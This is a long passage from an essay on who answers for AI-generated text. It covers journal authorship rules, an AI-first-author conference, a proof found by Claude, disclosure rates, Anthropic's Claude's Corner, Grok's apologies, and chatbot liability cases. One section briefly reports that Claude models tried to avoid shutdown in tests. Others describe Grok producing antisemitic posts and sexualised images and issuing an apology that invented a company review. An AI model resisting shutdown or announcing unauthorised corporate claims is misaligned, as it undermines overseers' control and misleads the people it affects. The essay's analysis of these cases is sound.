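Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors who use a model should describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, help with writing belongs in the acknowledgements, and help with collecting data, analysing it or making figures belongs in the methods. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that the statement should name the tool and its purpose. Authors should also review and edit the model's output, check it for plagiarism and credit any quoted material, and they may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. If they don't disclose that they used a model, the journal may need to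 take corrective action and may in some circumstances treat the omission as misconduct.

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask its permission before using a model. Manuscripts are confidential, so a reviewer needs the journal's explicit permission to upload one to a system that cannot guarantee confidentiality. Reviewers who use a model should tell the journal and make sure the review is valid.

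ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors whether and how they used AI, and to remember that some will not admit it. Editors may generally accept spell-checking, but they should judge generated content in the context of the work. A journal that uses AI for copy-editing should say so in its information for authors. Its editors are responsible for the accuracy of any podcasts or patient summaries it has a model produce.

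The new section sets stricter rules on who is accountable for a paper than on what readers must be told. Authors could write "We used ChatGPT for writing assistance" whether it fixed their commas or wrote the entire discussion. In both cases they would have named the tool and the purpose, but readers couldn't tell how much the model wrote. Fugh-Berman complained about "editorial assistance" for the same reason. Section V does not require authors to publish their prompts or mark the passages that a model wrote.

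### Contributors and a guarantor

ICMJE says its criteria reserve authorship for people who deserve credit and can take responsibility. A model may deserve credit without being able to take responsibility, and readers can't tell this from a byline.

Medical editors faced a version of this problem long before chatbots, as research teams grew and specialists signed papers they could only partly judge. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that journals stop using the word "author". A paper would list its contributors and what each had done, and one or more of them, the guarantors, would vouch for the integrity of the whole paper. In Goffman's terms, the list of contributions would identify the authors, and the guarantor would be the principal.

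ICMJE adopted part of this idea. It strongly encourages journals to publish what each person contributed, which it says removes much of the ambiguity about who did what. It also kept authorship, because a list of contributions doesn't settle how much work, or what quality of work, makes someone an author.

A contributor list like this could record that a model had found a proof or drafted a discussion, without implying that the model is accountable for either. It would also let the human sign more honestly, since a guarantor does not claim to have had the idea. But Rennie and colleagues wanted guarantors to come from among the contributors, with good reason, because someone who joins at the end and vouches for a paper after a quick read is effectively a guest author.

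### A conference that required AI first authors

In October 2025 an online conference reversed the usual rule by requiring every paper to have an AI system as its first author. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. The AI system had to have contributed substantially to the planning, execution and writing, and humans could be coauthors. Three language models reviewed all 253 complete submissions, human experts assessed the 79 with the best scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

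The humans on each team also filled in a checklist estimating how much of the work AI had done at four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the manuscript. They put the AI share at 95% or more at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers. Although these figures are self-reported, a reader learns far more from the checklist than from a line in the acknowledgements, and the organisers recommend that journals adopt something similar.

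The reviewing models were an unreliable safeguard. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated a review calling a paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results.

The organisers also ran software that looked up every reference. It found at least one reference without a match in more than half of the papers, and it posted public notices of concern. A missing match does not prove that a model invented the source, but some human coauthors reported that a high proportion of their references were invented or only loosely relevant. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that human coauthors need to check references carefully. Humans also presented the 14 papers that the conference highlighted. So although the models were listed first, their human coauthors were still responsible for checking and explaining the work.

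*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a more usual arrangement, involving a system of coding agents that automates parts of research. The system's developers used it for a study of how to train neural networks, checked and edited the manuscript, and submitted it to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it for a talk. They call the system a tool and write that the human authors "remain responsible" for the paper's methods and claims.

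### Two signatures on a proof that Claude found

The rule is under more strain in mathematics and theoretical computer science, because models now prove things that no human had managed to prove. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions that many other results in computer science relied on. One was that the time needed to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero must grow essentially as the square of n. The other was that the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points must grow essentially as the cube of n. The paper lowers the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

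The abstract credits Anthropic's Claude with discovering the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model developed the algorithm instead, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) with no human input. In September Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT under a confidentiality agreement. The company offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude, not the model that found the algorithm.

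The proof the two received was readable only by experts, lacked many citations, included reinvented steps that could have been cited, and gave only a randomised algorithm. They simplified it, added the missing citations, replaced the randomised algorithm with a deterministic one and extended the result to a harder problem. But Vassilevska Williams has said that they did not come up with the proof. After they finished the paper, Anthropic used an internal model to verify the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Only the two of them are listed as authors, and they "take full responsibility for this paper", including the parts that Claude helped them write.

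ICMJE's criteria fit this case reasonably well, though they do not bind computer scientists. Alman and Vassilevska Williams interpreted the result, rewrote it, approved the text and agreed to answer for it. Claude made the largest contribution and fails only the later criteria. A section headed "Acknowledgments and Methodology" provides much of what Rennie and colleagues wanted from a list of contributions. It states where the algorithm came from, which parts the authors replaced and which theorems Lean covers.

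It is much harder to say whose ideas the model drew on. In 2023 Shyan Akmal, then a student of Vassilevska Williams, wrote up an unsuccessful attempt to refute some related conjectures using an approach she had suggested. After the paper came out, Vassilevska Williams gave those notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models. Each refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and after one more prompt each produced an algorithm that, by known results, refutes both assumptions. Without the notes, each model failed three times. The experiment suggests that people in the field had come very close, and that a model's output can depend heavily on ideas whose source a reader could not identify. It does not show that Anthropic's internal model had seen the notes or anything like them. ICMJE makes humans responsible for attributing whatever a model takes from others, but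 even a careful signatory may be unable to do that.

When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, the technical paper named only "OpenAI" as its author. After the blog Computational Complexity named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the blog that the achievement belonged to the whole company. The blog agreed, and compared the byline with that of the physicists who found the Higgs boson, who signed as the "ATLAS Collaboration" but listed nearly three thousand names at the end. If OpenAI publishes the paper, the blog argues, it should likewise list everyone who worked on the model and name at least a corresponding author. ICMJE similarly requires groups to identify the members who can take responsibility. A company can be contacted and sued, so "OpenAI"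 is a better byline than a model's name, but it does not tell a mathematician whom to ask about a doubtful step.

### How often authors disclose

These arrangements depend on authors disclosing that they used a model, and most apparently do not. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Of the 75,172 papers they searched that were published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but He and Bu estimated from wording patterns that AI use was still about 40 times as common as disclosure.

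The figure of 40 is rough because it compares an estimated proportion of AI content with a count of papers, and the method cannot distinguish polished sentences from generated ones. He and Bu also searched only the methods and acknowledgements, although some journals ask for the statement just before the references. Even if they missed several disclosures for each one they found, a large gap would remain. Two-thirds of the disclosures they found came from journals with AI policies, roughly the share expected if the policies made no difference.

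Medical journals have since reported higher rates. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters about manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI. At the JAMA Network journals, the most common use was correcting or refining language (68%). These rates are based on what authors told journals at submission rather than on what the journals printed, and authors may be more likely to disclose AI use in response to a question on a form than a policy on a website. The summary still describes the rates as probably too low.

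Some researchers choose not to disclose their use of AI. The preprint *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites a 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17% of those in mid-career had let AI write part of a paper without declaring it, and 47% were willing to do so. He and Bu suggest that many authors don't know how much use they must report, and that others fear reviewers will doubt their originality.

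Clearer examples might help with the first problem. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosure, and opens with one. Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words from their definitions, and help with the bibliography, but wrote all of the text without it. The disclosure is two sentences long and could not be mistaken for an admission that a model wrote the essay.

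### Signing for work one did not do

Even with full disclosure, people would still be putting their names to work that a model did, and some mathematicians think this makes authorship meaningless. In a comment reposted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Giovanni Mongardi compares two people. One buys a finished paper, perhaps rewrites it, and learns what is in it. The other gives a model a known question, understands the answer and writes it down. Everyone condemns the first and some accept the second, but Mongardi thinks it would be impossible to tell them apart. The blog Computational Complexity describes a similar puzzle, in which a student seems to be doing half the work by email, but the researcher finds that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. The blog's view is that the student should be taken off the byline, though it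 would feel strange for the researcher to publish alone.

The 3SUM paper has some uncomfortable similarities to the Wyeth articles. A company with a commercial interest in the result produced the first version, chose two outside academics and offered them compensation, and they signed. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams told readers all of this, while Wyeth's arrangement depended on secrecy. They could also change the substance, and they replaced one of the model's reductions with known ones. Other experts can also check a proof by reading it, which nobody could do with the unpublished Monsanto studies behind the glyphosate review.

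The usual reply to Mongardi is that signing a paper means accepting a duty to check it, not claiming to have had the idea. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies, describes a long-standing norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* likewise treats proofs as a source of understanding as well as certainty. According to The Next Web, it advises mathematicians to disclose every AI tool they use, stay personally responsible for the correctness of their results and not list AI systems as authors. On this view, buying a paper is wrong mainly because the buyer hides the seller, so someone who uses a model openly and checks its proof has done nothing wrong.

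This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't answer the objection about credit. Universities hire and promote people for the papers that list them as authors, and a committee that counts papers will not read each paper's acknowledgements. If a signature now means "I checked this", "guarantor" is a more accurate word than "author" for the person who signs.

The reply also assumes that somebody can do the checking. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* warns that models can now give people arguments they can neither understand nor verify. Later in October 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm for a standard puzzle about setting switches to satisfy a list of conditions can do much better than trying every combination. Both companies had the proof verified in Lean. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written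 ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that Lean guarantees the steps, but not that the theorem in the computer file matches the one in the paper. Anthropic used AI models for that comparison too. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand, but did not compare them with the papers.

OpenAI recruited the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams to examine the work, and Williams brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. They took no payment, signed no confidentiality agreement, and said at the outset that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim". By declining to certify the proof before reading it, they avoided becoming its guest authors. As of late November, a reader who thought the file did not match the paper would have had to raise it with the companies.

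## Statements from a developer's own account: Claude's Corner and Grok's apology

Journals require a human to take responsibility for a model's work so that readers have someone to question. Two AI companies have taken other approaches on their own accounts. Anthropic publishes essays under the name of a retired model and tells readers that the model does not speak for the company. Elon Musk's company xAI runs an account for its chatbot Grok on the social network X, where both the company and the chatbot have posted apologies. Each company is both developer and deployer, so only one firm is in charge, but it is still hard to say whose position the statements represent.

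### How Anthropic came to publish a retired model's essays

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026. It was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, which includes a "retirement interview", a structured conversation meant to draw out the model's view of its retirement. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, staff told the model how people had used it and responded to it, and the model wrote that it hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. Asked about its preferences, it wrote that it was interested in sharing "musings, insights, or creative works" outside its usual work of answering queries. Anthropic writes that it suggested a blog and that the model agreed "enthusiastically".

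Some of the press reversed the order of events. A line above Hart's report, *Anthropic gives its retired Claude AI a Substack*, reads "The AI requested a blog." Anthropic had encouraged this reading by calling the newsletter, elsewhere in the same announcement, a response to Opus 3's "request for an ongoing channel". Both descriptions could fit one conversation, but the model had expressed only a general wish, in reply to a question that invited wishes, and the company picked the form, the website and the schedule. Anthropic also concedes that context and a model's trust in the company can bias the model's answers in these interviews.

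The newsletter, called Claude's Corner, began on February 25, 2026. Anthropic planned weekly essays for at least three months. Its staff would experiment with the prompts, which could be very short or include earlier essays, news or updates about the company. They would read each essay before posting it by hand, but would not edit it and would set "a high bar for vetoing any content". Anthropic added in the announcement that Opus 3 "does not speak on behalf of Anthropic" and that the company does not necessarily endorse the model's claims.

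So the essays also start from a prompt that somebody at Anthropic writes or chooses. Hart points out that the company did not specify what would justify a veto. It also did not say whether staff generate one draft of each essay or pick the best of several.

The first essay, "Greetings from the Other Side (of the AI Frontier)", opened with "Hello, world!" and made few checkable claims. According to Hart, who quotes it at length, the text described its author as "deeply grateful" to Anthropic for the opportunity and to readers for engaging with an AI. It promised "a window into the 'inner world' of an AI system" and listed subjects to come, including consciousness, the ethics of AI development and collaboration between humans and machines. No log could show whether anything in the model corresponded to the word "grateful", as with the stage directions in Claude's earlier conversations. Robby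 Starbuck's lawsuit against Google also raises the question of how far to trust a model's reports about itself.

More than 2,000 people had subscribed by the time of Hart's report. Much less is recorded about what happened to the newsletter after that. Anthropic had committed to weekly essays only until late May 2026.

### Who "makes" an essay under the Janus test

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court set out a securities-law test for separating the party that makes a statement from those who help produce it. Janus's investment advisory firm had helped prepare the prospectuses of a family of mutual funds. Shareholders in the parent company sued under Rule 10b-5, claiming that the prospectuses were misleading. The rule forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The Court ruled five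 to four that the adviser had not made the statements, because the funds were legally separate and had their own board.

Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making" a Statement Under Rule 10b-5* (2011) reports that the majority defined the maker of a statement as the party with "ultimate authority" over what it says and "whether and how to communicate it". Someone who "prepares or publishes a statement on behalf of another" is not its maker. The Court compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who may draft every word of a speech, while the person who delivers it controls what is said and takes the credit or the blame.

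This rule determines whom private investors can sue over one kind of falsehood. It doesn't govern newsletters, and no court has applied it to Claude's Corner. It is useful here only because it replaces the vague question of who is speaking with the practical questions of who controls the content and who controls its release.

Anthropic controls the release completely, since Opus 3 cannot publish an essay or take one down. Control of the content is more mixed. Opus 3 composes the sentences, but Anthropic trained the model, chooses the prompt and the background material, and can refuse the result. Anthropic has promised not to edit the essays, but it set that limit itself and could drop it, so it still has the authority to edit. By the Janus test, Anthropic makes the statements in Claude's Corner and Opus 3 is the speechwriter. Unusually, the essays carry the speechwriter's name, whereas a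 speech normally carries the politician's.

One objection to this conclusion is that the essays carry the model's name. The law firm Cooley notes that the Court also called attribution "strong evidence" that the named party, and nobody else, made a statement. But a name is evidence of who has authority over a statement, and Anthropic has already told the public who has it. In *Janus*, the prospectuses belonged to funds whose board could have refused to issue them.

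The other, stronger objection is that Anthropic says it will post the essays "on its behalf", meaning on behalf of Opus 3, and the Court does not treat someone who publishes on behalf of another as the maker of a statement. A printing firm, for example, is not the maker of the leaflets it prints. But the firm's customer can correct the leaflet, cancel the order or use a different printer, and Opus 3 can do none of these. The exclusion assumes that someone other than the publisher has final control over the statement, and no one other than Anthropic has that control here.

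The test has faults that would matter more in other cases. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that several people can make one statement together. The majority's rule also let an adviser that had helped write the prospectuses escape liability because another body had formal control. If a small company with no assets ran a model and had the final say over its posts, the same reasoning would treat that company as their maker, even if a developer had shaped nearly everything about them. The Supreme Court narrowed this gap in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), which held that a person who knowingly passes on someone else's false statement to investors can be liable for taking part in a fraud, even without having "made" the statement.

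### Reviewing essays without endorsing them

Anthropic reads every essay, decides to publish it, and says it may not agree with it. Similarly, a newspaper editor may check a letter for libel and print it despite thinking it foolish, and few readers assume the paper shares the writer's views. In that sense, Anthropic can coherently publish an essay about the inner life of a language model without believing that language models have one.

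The comparison fails at a different point, because a letter that a newspaper declines to endorse still has a writer who can be asked for evidence or sued. If Anthropic declines to endorse an essay, readers are left with only Opus 3. The model could generate an answer to a complaint, but only Anthropic could publish it, and the model has nothing to lose if the answer is wrong. In Goffman's terms, the disclaimer removes Anthropic as the obvious principal without supplying a new one.

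It would help to separate endorsement from accountability. If one of the essays said that the invented haulage firm had been fined, an Anthropic employee would have read that accusation before posting it. The company could truthfully say it had never endorsed the claim, but the firm's owner could still reasonably expect it to investigate, correct the essay and bear the consequences. Anthropic's notice covers endorsement but not accountability, and it is a weak defence for a publisher that read the essay beforehand.

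Kirk Ludwig argues that a principal's silence may amount to endorsement. Anthropic has not been silent, since it disclaimed the essays in general, but it wrote the disclaimer before seeing most of them, and it approves each one after reading it. The disclaimer is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic disagrees with a given sentence than an objection to that sentence would be.

The disclaimer is least convincing where an essay flatters its publisher. The first essay thanked Anthropic, which had trained and prompted the model, read the result and posted it. Wyeth's journal supplement also had a notice saying that the opinions were the authors' own, but Wyeth concealed the firm that wrote the articles. Anthropic has described its own part fairly fully, so readers can discount the praise. They cannot tell, though, whether the company has ever vetoed a less grateful essay. Even one such veto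 would mean that the published essays partly reflect the company's choice of what to post.

The promise not to edit matters more given how *The Guardian* edited an earlier AI-written piece. In September 2020 it published "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?", a first-person opinion piece credited to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, arguing that readers had nothing to fear from AI. A note below the piece explained that GPT-3 had been assigned that argument. GPT-3 had produced eight essays, and the editors had combined the best parts of each, cutting lines and changing the order. They said this took less time than editing many human contributors.

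The note was candid, but it contradicted the headline. The editors had become joint authors, and the "I" of the article was a composite that a human had assembled from eight separate outputs. Readers could not judge from the finished piece how well the model wrote unaided. Anthropic's rule prevents splicing, but staff could still generate eight essays and publish the one they liked, which would give the company a large say in the message without changing a sentence.

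### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models and wants to record their preferences, take them seriously and act on them when that is easy to do. Retiring a model is also a loss for people who are attached to it and researchers who study it, so Opus 3 remains available to paying users. The company also has a safety reason to retire models gently. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, some Claude models tried to avoid being shut down during tests, and Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in fictional scenarios in which a successor was about to replace it. If models' behaviour depends partly on how they expect to be treated, a gentler retirement might reduce that risk.

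These reasons help explain the odd editorial policy. If the company rewrote a newsletter meant to give a model's preferences an outlet, it would defeat the newsletter's purpose, and a company that publishes whatever the model writes will want to distance itself from the content. Anthropic admits the project "may sound whimsical, and in some ways it is", and does not promise to do the same for later models.

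Critics objected to Claude's Corner. The Register calls it a pretence in its headline, *Anthropic pretends 'retired' LLM is becoming a 'blogger'*, and says one would expect an outdated model to be switched off like any obsolete software. The Decoder is more worried about readers. It argues that vulnerable people already attribute consciousness to chatbots, and that a company supports this belief, and risks people's mental health for publicity, when it writes about a model's well-being and sets up a newsletter for it. The Decoder's main example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which some users called a friend and doctors linked to psychotic episodes. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against that model's closure.

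The GPT-4o example is only loosely comparable, because people talked to GPT-4o, whereas subscribers to Claude's Corner read an occasional essay. OpenAI also admitted that it had failed to control GPT-4o's harmful effects, while The Decoder offers no evidence that the newsletter harmed anyone. The Decoder's point about publicity is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic benefits when people find its models interesting, whatever its motives.

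The dispute is mostly about whether the "I" refers to anyone. Readers can work out who is accountable for an essay without settling that question, because a complaint has to go to Anthropic either way. Even if Opus 3 really has preferences, it cannot issue a correction without Anthropic's help, and if it has none, Anthropic has published text that its software generated.

### xAI's apology of July 2025

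Grok answers questions publicly on X when users tag its account. In early July 2025, it began to praise Adolf Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI then used Grok's account to write about Grok in the third person. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that a post on the evening of July 8 read "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok" and said that xAI was removing them.

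A longer statement followed on the same account during the night of July 11. It began, "First off, we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced." The rest, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), attributed the posts to a code update that had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". According to the statement, old code had made Grok pick up the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI took the chatbot offline for a time and removed the instructions it blamed.

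News outlets disagreed about who had apologised. KOST's headline attributed the apology to the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* named the team, and Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, named the company. Engadget and Gold were right, because the apology described an internal investigation and a repair, and used "we" for the people who had carried them out.

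xAI's apology admitted that something had gone badly wrong and said what the company had changed, but it blamed an update, and people write updates. Michigan Public reports that the weekend before the posts, Grok's instructions had gained a line telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on July 8. But the revised instructions, printed in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, contain nearly the same line, now with a demand for empirical evidence. The Decoder calls the company's explanation a flimsy excuse and argues that the deeper cause was Musk's wish to build his politics into the model. A few lines of instructions can't prove that, but the article also notes that outsiders know little about how xAI trains Grok, so they can't easily check the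 company's explanation either.

### The two notes of January 2026

Six months later, a different kind of apology appeared on Grok's account. X users had found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes, and the altered picture would appear publicly under her post. Some did this with pictures of children. Chan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments in several parts of the world protested.

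One user asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The reply, addressed "Dear Community", began "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025". It described an image of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing, said this might have broken US law, and called it "a failure in safeguards". It ended with "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues" and was signed "Sincerely, Grok".

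Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reproduces that note and a second one, which the account posted when a user requested "a defiant non-apology". The second note said, "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off," and was signed "Unapologetically, Grok". Other users asked for the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*.

Many news organisations reported only the remorseful version. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (Molloy, 2026) collects examples. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Reuters used "Grok says", and CNBC reported Grok as saying that it was "urgently fixing" the problem. IBTimes UK's headline, "Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'", even presented the statement as a confession. Techdirt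 found that Reuters later changed its headline but that most of the others were still online.

xAI had said nothing of the kind. Reuters asked it for comment and received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". On January 2, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology* (2026) reported that a search of the feeds of Grok, xAI, Musk and X Safety, the platform's safety team, had turned up no official acknowledgement. X Safety did post a response the next day. It offered no apology, and Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) describes it as blaming the users who had written the prompts and warning that they could lose their accounts or face legal consequences. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, wrote on January 6 that nobody at xAI had issued any statement, which seems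 to be true of xAI itself but overlooks the post by X Safety.

The platform's official position, that users had misbehaved, was therefore almost the reverse of the headlines, which reported the failed safeguards described in Grok's note. There was also no sign of the urgent repair. Days after the note, Grok posted at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, according to a Wired review cited by Techdirt. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X eventually restricted the feature, but only after an outcry from governments.

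Reporters had some excuse. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whom Lorenz quotes, sympathised with those who asked the company for comment, received an insult, and had only Grok's reply to print. They might also have remembered that xAI had used the same account for a real statement in July. But the request for a heartfelt apology was public, and Ars Technica had noticed by January 2 that a user had asked for the note. Gizmodo also reported this.

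### What the January note lacked as an apology

Molloy and Techdirt both argue that Grok cannot apologise because it is not sentient and only generates plausible text. They may well be right, but this isn't the most useful objection to the headlines, because it would rule out remorse by Grok but not settle whether the note could count as xAI's apology. Companies are not sentient either, and the public accepts apologies from them. It also doesn't matter much who or what writes the words. If xAI's chief executive had read Grok's note, agreed with it and reposted it as the company's position, xAI would have adopted the note as its own apology, even though a model wrote it.

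Nobody with the authority to apologize issued the January note. An apology has to come from the party that did the wrong or from someone who can speak for that party. In July xAI met this condition because it had built and run the chatbot. The January note included the words "xAI is reviewing", although nobody at xAI had told the model to announce a review or confirmed that one was under way. An employer would question a human press officer who invented a review. Even if Grok were conscious, it would have been in the same position, because feeling regret does not give an employee the right to announce company policy.

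In their work on chatbots, Magnus and colleagues use Nick Smith's list of what the fullest apologies contain. The list also includes an agreed record of the facts, acceptance of blame, reform, and redress. The January note covered the facts reasonably well, since it gave a date, described the image and raised the possibility of a crime. It also used the language of blame. Its commitment to reform was empty, because the model could not change its own safeguards and the company kept the feature running. It offered no redress. The note was addressed to the "community" of X users and mentioned the two girls only as part of the incident.

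An apology also has to rule out the opposite message. A person who tells one neighbour "I'm sorry" and the next "Deal with it" has apologised to neither, or has at least given both good reason to doubt the apology. Grok's account posted both kinds of message in a single thread, and each was a competent answer to the request that prompted it. The remorseful post shows that somebody wanted to read remorse, but it isn't evidence of what xAI regretted or of whether the chatbot was capable of regret.

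The headlines made it look as if the company had apologized when it had not. Molloy calls this "a gift to tech companies that would rather not answer for their products' failures". It is unclear whether xAI wanted this. It may simply have ignored the press, as its automatic reply suggests. But a reader who believed that Grok had confessed and was fixing the fault had less reason to ask what Musk or his managers were doing about it.

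### A named publisher and a shared account

The Janus test gives a less clear answer for Grok than for Claude's Corner. xAI had ultimate authority over the account. It had set the chatbot up to post without review, and in July it had shown that it could remove posts and take the whole system offline. But the users who asked for remorse or defiance largely decided the content of the two notes, and xAI may have known nothing about either note before it was public. Arguably, a company that lets a machine publish automatically has decided "whether and how to communicate" everything the machine posts. A Hamburg court has treated a claim from the Grok account as xAI's own. That seems a fair way to decide who must correct a falsehood, but it would be a strange way to decide what xAI believes, since it would commit the company to both the apology and the non-apology.

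Anthropic's arrangement is easier for a reader to use, despite the problems with its disclaimer. Someone at Anthropic has read each Claude's Corner essay and chosen to post it, and the company has said so. Anyone wronged by an essay would know where to write, and Anthropic could not claim that it hadn't known what the text said.

Readers of the Grok account first have to establish who is speaking, because a statement that xAI's staff drafted after an investigation appears under the same name and picture as one that a stranger prompted a moment ago. The pronoun "we" does not identify the speaker either. In July it meant the company, but Futurism reports that in January the chatbot also used it in a reply to a user who had spent days flagging the images. Only the surrounding thread showed that a user had prompted the reply, and a screenshot or headline leaves the thread out.

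## Courts that treat a chatbot's words as the deployer's own

xAI could leave reporters guessing whether Grok's apology was its own. Judges have to decide such questions once somebody has lost money or reputation over what a model generated. In four cases between 2024 and 2026, one in Canada and three in Germany, they held the deployer to the words. They relied on different legal rules, though, and some of those rules reach further than others.

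### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces part of the reply, which invited passengers who had "already travelled" to claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page the reply linked to, ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare both ways and applied for the discount six days later. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link to the policy, but the airline still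 paid nothing.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording was Rivers's, but the airline's own argument was hardly better, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their human representatives tell customers.

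Rivers replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Rivers also found that Moffatt did not have to follow the link, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

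The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care as well as a false statement. Rivers found a lack of care without knowing how the airline had tested the chatbot, because the airline supplied no evidence of its testing. The airline also did not explain what kind of system the chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model. A company that could prove it tested carefully and corrected errors quickly might, in theory, have a stronger defense.

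Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Rivers calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, though by the fares listed in the decision they should have been $20 higher. Rivers did not treat the chatbot's reply as a contract, but Air Canada still had to pay Moffatt roughly the discount described in the reply, even though none of its staff had promised it to Moffatt. The decision does not bind other courts.

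### Campact and the Grok account

Air Canada's chatbot was answering a customer about the airline's own prices, whereas Grok answers strangers on any subject, including organisations that have never dealt with xAI. On August 6, 2025, the Grok account replied to a German user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a political campaign group, with the description "high share from federal funds; politically active" (in translation). The post cited the television news programme *Tagesschau* and parliamentary reports as its sources.

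Campact is funded by private donations, according to Heise's *LG Hamburg*, and denied receiving state money directly or indirectly. Campact asked the Hamburg Regional Court (*Landgericht*, or LG) for an interim injunction, a provisional order to stop the harm before a full trial. The court granted it on September 23, 2025, without an oral hearing, and threatened xAI with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

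In LG Hamburg (2025), only three of the order's nine numbered paragraphs of reasons deal with the fact that a machine composed the post. The court saw no reason to think that X users would discount a claim because it came from an AI account. If anything, it expected them to give Grok's answers particular weight, because Grok itself described them as based on facts. By this reasoning, an assurance like the haulage post's "I checked the records" makes the operator's position worse.

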